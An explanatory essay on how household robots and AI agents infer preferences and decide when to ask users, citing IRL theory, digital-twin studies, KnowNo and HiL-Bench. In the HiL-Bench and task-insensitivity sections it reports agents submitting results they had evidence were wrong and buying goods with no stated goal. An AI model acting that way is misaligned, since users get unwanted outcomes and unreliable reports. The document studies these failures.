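H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome known in advance has none. H(G|X) is the uncertainty about the goal when the robot has only the context. The mutual information, I(G;U|X), is how much of that uncertainty information about the user removes, and H(G|X,U) is how much remains. The identity H(G|X) = I(G;U|X) + H(G|X,U) is true by definition, because mutual information is defined as the difference between the two entropies.

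For example, U might be where the family keeps its oats. Here are 100 invented households that look alike until the robot opens the doors:

| | Cereal in the cupboard | Cereal in the pantry |
|---|---|---|
| Oats in the cupboard | 54 | 4 |
| Oats in the pantry | 6 | 36 |

Before the robot finds the oats, its uncertainty is 0.97 bits, almost as much as for a coin toss. Finding them reduces the uncertainty by 0.51 bits on average, to 0.46. If the robot then puts the cereal with the oats, it will be right in 90 homes instead of 60.

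A better model doesn't change any of these numbers, because they describe the households. It only helps the robot make full use of the information it has. General data about a million more kitchens can't make the robot right in more than 60 of these 100 homes if it still can't tell them apart. Personal data can reduce the last term, even to zero if the family has said where the cereal goes and meant it. But no earlier record can do that for a couple who form their preference only when somebody asks.

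Information about the user doesn't always improve the guess, either. Suppose a clue raises the chance that the cupboard is right to 70% in half the homes and lowers it to 50% in the other half. The cupboard is still at least as good a guess as any other in every home, so the robot keeps guessing it and is right just as often as before.

### Why watching people doesn't settle what they want

The oats helped because the robot took their position as a sign of what the family wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning likewise infers a person's reward function from their behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell point out that many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. One of them scores everything at zero, which makes every action equally good.

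Suppose a mother always puts the cereal in the cupboard above the bowls. She may want it near the bowls, or she may want it out of her toddler's reach. Both explanations fit everything the robot has seen. If the family moves the bowls to a low drawer, the robot should move the cereal only if she wants it near them. The robot can learn which explanation is right by watching what she does after the move, so more varied data reduces this kind of ambiguity.

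Some uncertainty about a user's goals remains however much the robot watches. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider people who don't always act in their own interests. They treat behavior as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a "planner", which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including habits and mistakes. The robot sees only the behavior and has to infer both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

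Suppose a father leaves the cereal on the counter every morning. Here are four explanations:

| What he wants | How he turns wishes into actions | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal on the counter | Does what he wants | Leave it |
| Cereal in the cupboard | Never remembers to put it away | Put it in the cupboard |
| Cereal in the cupboard | Always does the opposite of what he wants | Put it in the cupboard |
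| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit | Either |

All four predict that a box will be on the counter tomorrow, so even a robot that could predict everything he does would not know whether to put the box away.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the third explanation, even though nobody would take it seriously. The true explanation consists of a set of wishes and a planner. Reversing both gives the same behavior, and the reversed pair takes hardly any more words to describe. Some useless explanations are even simpler than the true one. For instance, the robot could assume that the father gets a point for whatever he does, and it would then treat his forgetfulness as one of his preferences.

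An explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. Their result also concerns a learner that assumes nothing about people. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they couldn't have deduced from observation alone, and that a machine would need such assumptions built in.

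A common assumption is that people make good choices more often than bad ones, according to a fixed formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that behavior then determines the reward function except for two kinds of adjustment. A reward function can include a bonus that is always cancelled later, such as one point for opening the cupboard and minus one for closing it. It can also shift reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average value. Neither adjustment affects what the person should do in the kitchen where they were observed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result in a more general setting, where behavior also leaves open the reward for situations that never arise. If nobody in the family has ever broken a teapot, their behavior gives no evidence about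 what to do with a broken one.

These results hold only if the assumption is true of the people in question, and the father who never remembers his cereal is a counterexample. The robot could ask him, and his answer can settle what a year of watching him at breakfast could not. His answer is behavior too, so the robot has to assume that he means what he says. The wording of a question can affect the answer, but this is usually a safer assumption than that his actions on a rushed morning reflect what he wants.

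### Learning from three demonstrations

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models infer preferences from behavior that is easy to interpret. Xu, Yang and colleagues compiled 290 household preferences and simulated users who follow them. In each case, the model got three demonstrations of a user's past behavior, then a vague instruction in a new room. The demonstrations showed several habits at once, so the model had to work out which one mattered for the new task.

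One simulated user likes fruit on the bed. In the demonstrations, oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry end up there, while a DVD goes on a table and a textbook on a bookshelf. The new room contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. A small model, Llama 3, put all three on the bed, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put only the grape and the banana there.

Xu and colleagues score a plan by its edit distance from the correct one, which is the number of steps somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If the robot carries the grape to the table and puts it down there, when it should have used the bed, two steps need replacing and the error is 2. The latest version of the paper, from 2026, gives these average errors for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

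| What GPT-5.5 planned from | Rules for placing and handling things (about 16 steps) | Rules for the order of tasks (about 36 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| The three demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| The preference it inferred from them and stated first | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| The true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

When GPT-5.5 was given the user's true preference, it made almost no mistakes in placing things, so nearly all of its placement error came from not knowing what the user wanted. Planning a long series of tasks, however, was difficult in itself.

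GPT-5.5 didn't need more demonstrations for the drop from 6.07 to 2.41. It already had the evidence but hadn't used it well. Much of the benefit may come from simply telling a model to look for a preference. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched videos of the demonstrations, cut its placement error from 8.72 to 4.56 when it considered the user's preference without writing it down, and to 4.28 when it wrote the preference down first.

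Newer models do better on part of this task. When planning directly from the demonstrations, GPT-4.1 had a placement error of 7.42 and GPT-5.5 had an error of 6.07. When the models stated the preference first, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than GPT-5.5, with an error of 2.26. The gains were larger on video, where the older GPT-4V identified 48% of the placement preferences and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 63%. GPT-5.5 identified 92%, but it worked from written logs of every action and didn't have to recognize anything.

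GPT-5.5 also identified 82% of the placement preferences without any demonstrations. This would be impossible if the simulated users differed much in ways the model couldn't see. If half of them kept eggs in the fridge and half in the pantry, no model could get more than 50% of the egg cases right without evidence about the user. The model must therefore have had other help with many of the answers. It chose from a list of all the possible preferences, which a real robot wouldn't have, and the simulator chose each preference before the objects, so the objects may have been clues. For the order of tasks, where common sense helps less, GPT-5.5 got 19% right without demonstrations and 78% with them.

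The simulated users' preferences are also unusually easy to infer. A program carries them out exactly, so the users never forget the cereal, change their minds or live with someone who puts it elsewhere. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss subtler variation in what people do. The researchers also give the model the relevant demonstrations, which a household robot would have to find among months of records.

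### Simulating real people

Researchers have not run a comparable test with a thousand real kitchens, but they have tried to predict how real individuals answer survey questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the largest gains from personal data in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and views on society. The participants then filled in questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and answered the same questions again two weeks later.

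The researchers gave a language model one person's records at a time and had it answer as that person, without the answers it was supposed to predict. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which produced these results on 150 questions:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
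| A few demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 59.3% corresponds to the 60% in the cereal example, but it comes from real data. It is the highest accuracy possible on this sample when predicting the same answer to a given question for everyone, even with perfect knowledge of how often people chose each option. With a personal interview, the model scored well above that limit.

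Using a better model also helped. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about four points whichever records it had. With demographic facts alone, GPT-4o must have scored about 56% or 57%, so the newer model only roughly matched the score from always guessing the most common answer. There isn't much room for another gain of that size without more information about each person.

General data helped more when combined with personal data. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. It scored 62.2% with only demographic facts about the person and 75.2% with the person's interview and survey answers. Without this training, it had scored 69.0% with the same interview and survey answers. Training on other people's answers apparently helped the model interpret a person's own, much as earlier users' shelves helped the collaborative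 filter interpret a new user's.

Some of this success came from finding what the person had already said. Even after the researchers removed questions that duplicated the interview, interviewees had directly answered about one question in ten and said enough to infer the answers to about four in ten. The model also did fairly well with much shorter interviews, scoring 67.1% after the researchers deleted 80% of the transcript at random.

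The two-hour interviews didn't help the model predict choices involving real money. Participants played games in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Similarly, interviewing an owner about tidiness might not help a robot predict how she wants her desk arranged.

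### Digital twins and new questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, based on that person's records. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions so that others could build and test twins. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their responses with their twins'.

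They gave partial credit for near misses. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows how well the twins capture which people give higher answers than others.

| What the twin had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
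| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to a twin that had only demographic facts thus improved the correlation but barely improved accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy. If two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, a model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that answers 3 and 5 is off by the same amount, even though it ranks the two people correctly. Ranking its user correctly among other people doesn't help a robot choose a shelf unless it also picks the right shelf.

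Newer models didn't close the gap. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results overall from the older GPT-4.1. Their simulations of individual people gave answers closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the opposite using Claude Opus 5.5 and richer personal records. Their simulations matched the real person on 73% of answers and the generic model on 64%.

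The studies differ in their models, their scoring and how closely the questions related to the records. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from interviews and surveys about attitudes. Peng and colleagues used personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices to predict responses to new experiments on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. In terms of the identity, a large amount of personal data can still have little mutual information with a particular goal; for example, a robot may learn more about the cereal from seeing the oats than from its owner's answers to a hundred personality questions.

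*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows how much it matters that a record matches the question. It uses the Twin-2K-500 data to examine the part of people's answers that is specific to both the person and the question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this part, while a twin built on GPT-4.1-mini recovered 10%. The comparison favors the earlier answer because it addresses the exact question, but a robot that remembers what its user said last month has the same advantage.

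Average accuracy can hide such failures. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of answers to personality questionnaires and found that many models had low average errors simply because they stayed close to what people in general would answer. A tidying robot could likewise score well across a city by treating every household as typical, while repeatedly failing the same unusual families.

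### How well people predict themselves

Researchers often report a model's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The first version of Park and colleagues' work became known for a figure of 85%, which was the model's accuracy divided by how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure wasn't the share of answers the model got right.

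The division makes sense, because nobody should expect a model to predict a slip of the finger, but it makes weak predictors look better than they are. In the newer results, giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3 / 79.5, or about 75%. In *Twin-2K-500*, which gave partial credit, the twins scored 71.7% and people's own second answers scored 81.7%, so the twins' ratio is 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% when divided by the same 81.7%.

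A model can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. Suppose someone says "cupboard" nine times out of ten and "pantry" the other time, at random. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts "cupboard" will be right 90% of the time. GPT-4o predicted people's answers better than their own repeated answers did on a few survey questions, including one about whether the person's mother had worked while they were growing up.

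On such factual questions, the model may have corrected a slip, and a robot could do the same if its user said "pantry" by mistake. But if she was undecided, a robot that predicts her usual answer still doesn't know what she wants today. The retest figures don't separate slips from indecision or from real changes of mind. They also come from surveys, and people may well be more consistent about where their cereal goes than about whether the government spends too much on roads.

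### Which part of the gap shrinks

A robot with a poor model would put the cereal in the right place in fewer than 60 of the 100 invented households, because it might misjudge where people usually keep cereal or fail to recognize the pantry. Better models and more general data can close this part of the gap, and they have more or less done so on Park and colleagues' survey questions.

To get from 60 homes to 90, the robot has to look at the family's oats. Better perception would help it find them, and a better model would help it see why they matter. GPT-5.5's unused demonstrations also suggest that current systems don't use all the evidence they have. But a newer model in the same closed kitchen has no access to the oats, so it is still limited to 60 homes.

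The last ten of the 100 families keep their oats and cereal apart. Other records, such as a video of breakfast or something the family said last week, could help the robot predict where many of them keep each one. With enough of these records, the robot could in principle get all 100 families right, provided that each family has settled on a place and keeps to it. It can't predict the right place if a family hasn't decided, or if the family moved its cereal this morning and left no sign of the change. After an unrecorded move, more data about where the cereal used to be would make the robot more confident about the wrong shelf.

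## Whether an agent can tell when it needs the user

A robot that is confident about the wrong shelf has no reason to ask the user which shelf is right. STARS avoided this problem by having the user approve every goal. A robot that asks only when necessary must judge for itself when it needs the user's answer.

The language model's confidence is the obvious signal of whether an agent needs the user, but language models can be confident and wrong. A score of 0.48 for the cupboard means little until somebody has checked how often options with similar scores are right.

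### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that turns a model's scores into a rule for when to ask for help. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, labels them A to D, and adds option E for anything not listed. It then gives the model the list as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. Ren and colleagues score letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so it is a poor measure of how good the plan is.

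KnowNo sets a cutoff for these scores using a method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect calibration cases with known right answers and give each case a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's score for the right answer. A high nonconformity score means the model gave the right answer a low score.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. With N cases and an allowed error of ε, the cutoff is the nonconformity score at this position, counting up from the smallest:

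position = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up = 20 × 0.8 = 16

If the 16th smallest score is 0.7, every option to which the model gives at least 0.3 goes into the prediction set. This set is built to contain the right option with a chosen probability. When the model gives the cupboard 0.48 and the pantry 0.41, both go into the set and the robot asks the user. When it gives the cupboard 0.85, no other option can reach 0.3, so the robot puts the cereal there without asking.

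The rule works because, when a new case resembles the 19 calibration cases, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has 16 chances in 20 of being among the lowest 16, and whenever it is, the set contains the right option.

This argument doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate, because with a worse model the system asks the user more questions rather than making more mistakes. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which favored the letters D and E whatever they stood for. The system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

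Even with a perfect model, the robot would still ask where the cereal goes. If 60% of similar households keep it in the cupboard and the rest keep it in the pantry, the model should score the two options 0.6 and 0.4, and both pass the cutoff. Asking is right here because a robot relying on general data can't choose correctly in more than 60% of those homes.

### How much KnowNo asked

In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. Without help, it would have been right 62% of the time. KnowNo needed help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added options to the list until their combined scores passed a threshold, needed help in 81% to choose equally good plans. Across their experiments, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced human help by 10% to 24%.

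Another test of KnowNo is closer to the cereal problem. A robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and Skittles, but the language model had only some of these preferences. Without help, its plans were right in 41% of trials. With KnowNo they were right in 76%, just above the target of 75%, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. When the missing information is a preference, a robot that correctly notices what it lacks may have to ask almost every time.

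*CoFineLLM* (2025) points out that promising a higher success rate lengthens the lists and leads to frequent questions, so it trains the planning model to produce shorter lists with the same guarantee. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that handles images and text and checks a robot's possible actions before the robot commits to one.

### Users the guarantee doesn't protect

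The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this is less plausible when an agent takes many steps, because each action changes what it faces next. Ren and colleagues address this by treating a whole sequence as one case and using its lowest score. Their method doesn't account for changes made after calibration, such as the family reorganizing the kitchen.

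A small batch of calibration cases can also be unrepresentative by chance. With 19 cases and a target of 80%, about 13% of batches would set a cutoff that keeps the right option less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff so that 99% of batches would meet their target rate.

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If a couple with empty shelves would agree to either of two places the robot named, KnowNo would count both answers as successes, but the guarantee would not show whether the couple had wanted either one.

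The most serious limit for a household is that the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 90 of every 100 users have ordinary habits and ten don't. If the right option stays on the list 85% of the time for the ordinary users and 35% of the time for the others, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80. This meets the 80% guarantee, even though the list omits the right option 65% of the time for the unusual users.

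In many of those failures, the robot would not ask the user first. If the model always scores the cupboard at 0.85, the robot never asks where the cereal goes, even in homes that keep it in the pantry, where the question is most needed.

Calibrating the robot on its own user would help. Ren and colleagues imagine the robot collecting cases from the person it lives with, and the guarantee would then cover that person's tasks on average. But the kitchen in the STARS experiments held only 35 objects, so a user who had supplied 400 answers, or even 19, would already have told the robot where many of the objects go.

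### Software agents that had to notice what was missing

Software agents, which write code or query databases for a user, now provide much more evidence about whether models notice missing information. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues took 300 tasks that leading models could already do and had experts remove or obscure three to five necessary facts in each. They call each missing or obscured fact a blocker.

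A fact is missing in 42% of the blockers. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, a region whose boundaries people draw differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

The agents could question another language model that simulated a person. It returned the missing fact if a question targeted a blocker, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking, so lucky guesses hardly affect the results.

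The models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when they were given all the facts, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Most of the drop came from failing to get the facts, since the same models could do the work once they had them.

To score the asking itself, Trinh and colleagues use two measures. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it resolves by asking. They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

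Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, so it can't get a good score by asking about everything. These are the results for the database tasks, which contained about four blockers each:

| Model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
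|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

Few of the gaps were visible in the instructions alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Likewise, a robot told to "put the cereal away" can't tell that there are two sensible places for it until it opens some doors.

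### How the agents failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on false assumptions and seldom detected that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column measuring economic resilience, even though the documentation stated that no such column existed. Gemini's questions were frequent but often too broad to get a useful answer.

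Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem but did not act on it. In eight of the 20 database failures that the sorting model attributed to its pursuing the wrong objective or inventing information, it submitted a result despite clear evidence that the result was wrong, when it could have asked the user.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds the same split between recognizing a gap and acting on it. Models could often tell whether a question was ambiguous when asked directly, but they rarely asked for clarification when given the question to answer. Giving them background documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

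Training can improve an agent's ability to tell when it needs the user. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward for the share of blockers it had found. Even without that final reward, a question has a positive expected reward whenever its chance of being relevant is more than one in four. The model's questions and its pass rate both improved. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had apparently learned something general about noticing gaps. But this kind of training needs a list of what is missing from each task, and nobody has such a list for the tasks a robot would do in a family's kitchen.

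### What changed during 2026

In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested agents in the programs people normally run them in. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%. The researchers then gave Codex a separate tool for asking questions and told it that it had to ask or it would fail. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and it passed 53% of the tasks. Codex could already find many of the gaps, but by default it went ahead without asking.

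Similar instructions raised Claude Code only to between 12% and 15%. A rule that stopped it from inferring answers from existing code had more effect. Its habit of working things out for itself is useful in most programming but harmful when the code contains a plausible answer that isn't the one the user wants.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% there but 24% in the original paper, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Within the ranking, though, the best models pass about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, and they can't pass without getting the missing facts.

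So the large gap of early 2026 describes current agents poorly. But the ranking counts a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded 41% of the time would pass about 80% of tasks (1 − 0.59³). A robot putting away the cereal gets one attempt, and nobody tells it to try again if it doesn't ask.

### Acting without any task

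In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from the middle of recorded tasks and removed the goal by replacing the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see what had happened so far and which actions were available, and its instructions said it could ask the user a question.

GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science lab and 94.6% in an online shop. The four other models tested acted in most of their responses in each setting, except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which acted in 41.9% of its responses in the science lab.

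The surroundings strongly affected whether the agent acted. Liu and colleagues separated situations with an obvious next step, such as standing at a closed cabinet with an object in hand, from those where the agent still had to choose an object or a destination. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when there was an obvious next step and in 28.9% when there wasn't. It was responding to uncertainty about its next step, and an open cupboard can make that step obvious without showing what the user wants.

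Going ahead can be reasonable here. The recorded steps came from attempts to do a real task, so they carry some evidence about what it was, and opening a cabinet can serve many goals. This defense is weaker in the online shop. In one case where the agent had already selected grey curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, but reasoned that it wouldn't have clicked grey unless the user wanted grey, and bought them. A tidying robot could likewise mistake its own earlier guess about the crackers for the family's wish.

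Some models almost always wrote that they lacked the user's requirements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of the 960 responses in which it acted in the shop. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did, but it also returned very little of its reasoning, so it may have detected the problem without this appearing in the returned text.

Liu and colleagues think training may be partly responsible. When they trained seven smaller models on recorded tasks, the models' attention to the task description generally fell and their attention to the current scene rose. If the next action is usually obvious from the scene, a model can learn to predict it without using the goal. One trained model correctly restated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

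They reduced this problem by measuring the difference between how well a model predicts each recorded response under the real task and under a similar but different one, and penalizing the model if that difference shrinks during training. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. An agent can therefore fail by not using a goal it was given, as well as by not noticing that one is missing.

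### How often Claude Code asks

Agents in real use ask more than these tests might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, according to the software company Cosmic, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones.

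This is some evidence that the model detects when it is uncertain. In a later post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. Anthropic also says that an agent can fill some gaps through research, while others are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

But the rate of asking doesn't show whether Claude Code asked about the right things. Suppose an agent asks a question in 16 of 100 turns, and ten of those 100 turns needed the user. It may have asked in all ten and added six unnecessary questions, or it may have asked only in turns that didn't need the user and guessed in all ten turns that did. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which turns needed the user, including those where the agent didn't ask.

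On HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about as many questions per software task (4.7) as per database task (4.5), but it found only 35% of the blockers in the software tasks, compared with 61% in the database tasks. The share of its questions that addressed a real blocker was also lower for software, at 26% compared with 54%.

Asking more questions can even make the result worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models using a strategy that relied heavily on clarification answered 59.8% of one set of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 63.5% when they had no special strategy. They also asked many more repeated and irrelevant questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a better test, which pairs each task where the agent should stop with a similar one where it should go ahead. An agent that always asks will therefore fail half the tasks.

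Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while others were to gather test results or get passwords and access. When people interrupted Claude Code, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). At least some of those interruptions were probably for things Claude Code could have asked about.

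Interruptions are also a poor measure of how often something went wrong. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which Anthropic thinks is partly because new users approve each action beforehand. Users can also only interrupt when they notice a problem. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that a planning feature may affect the figures.

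Claude Code's 3% pass rate in the May tests doesn't contradict its frequent questions in real use. To pass, it had to find all of several hidden gaps, whereas in real use any question counts, including a request for a password. The model, the period and the kinds of task also differed.

### From code to kitchens

Much of this should also apply to robots that use language models as planners, since the planner still has to detect when it needs information from the user. Liu and colleagues' household test is close to a tidying robot's job, although their agents read descriptions of rooms and did not handle objects.

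A robot can also fail to notice that it needs the user because it hasn't perceived everything relevant. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object. If the robot's camera doesn't pick up the pantry door, the pantry may not appear on the list of options, and the cupboard will look like the only choice. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it decides, but in the office kitchen the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and completed the task only 76% of the time.

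Gaps are probably also harder to notice in a kitchen than in HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues accepted a blocker only if it had one exact answer that an agent couldn't guess. The cereal would fail that test, because a guess is right in 60% of homes. Guessing is therefore less harmful for a household robot than for a coding agent, but a robot that guesses can go for months without asking and seem to be doing well.

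If a robot were 99% sure that the owner of the cracked teapot would throw it out, KnowNo would leave only one option on the list and the robot wouldn't ask. A simpler approach could be for the robot to ask before throwing anything away, however confident it is, just as Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action regardless of the model's confidence.

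## Which questions to ask, and what they cost the user

Asking the user before throwing anything away would add only a few questions a day, while asking before putting anything away would add dozens. For ordinary tidying, the robot therefore has to judge whether each question would prevent enough mistakes to be worth asking.

Suppose a misplaced item causes the household 10 points of annoyance and a question causes 1. If a robot is 60% sure the cereal goes in the cupboard, acting on that guess would cause an expected 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of annoyance, so it should ask. If it is 97% sure the ketchup goes in the refrigerator, the expected annoyance is only 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points, so it should act. With these values, the robot should ask when its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

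The answer may be useful more than once. If the robot will put away ketchup 20 times and nobody would correct it, the expected loss rises to 6, so the robot should ask once and remember the answer.

| Decision | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask, at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal, one box | 40% | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Ketchup, one bottle | 3% | 10 | 0.3 | No |
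| Ketchup, 20 bottles, no corrections | 3% | 200 | 6 | Yes, once |
| Cereal, if the user will notice and redirect the robot | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| Throwing out the cracked teapot | 1% | 500 | 5 | Yes |

The robot should ask about the teapot even when it is 99% certain of the answer, because the loss would be permanent. The owner's right to decide is another reason to ask, which this calculation doesn't include.

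The general quantity is the value of information, which is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the robot hears the answer before acting:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

For the cereal, this is 0 − (−4) = 4 if the user's answer is always right. But suppose she names the right place only nine times in ten. If she says "cupboard" when the robot asks about the ketchup, the chance that it belongs there rises from 3% to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.097), or 22%, so the refrigerator is still the better choice. Since no single answer would change what the robot does, asking only once has no value, even for 20 bottles. The robot would have to ask again after hearing "cupboard". If she repeats it, and her errors are independent, the chance rises to 71% and the cupboard becomes the better choice.

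### Uncertainty that isn't worth resolving

A robot may not know which of two identical shelves a family prefers. If the family doesn't care, asking would remove a lot of the robot's uncertainty without improving the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes systems that keep asking until they are sure enough, because these systems ignore how the answer will be used.

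REVOIR has a language model write several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates how users with each of those wishes would answer and estimates how well it could then do the task. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many correct answers as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

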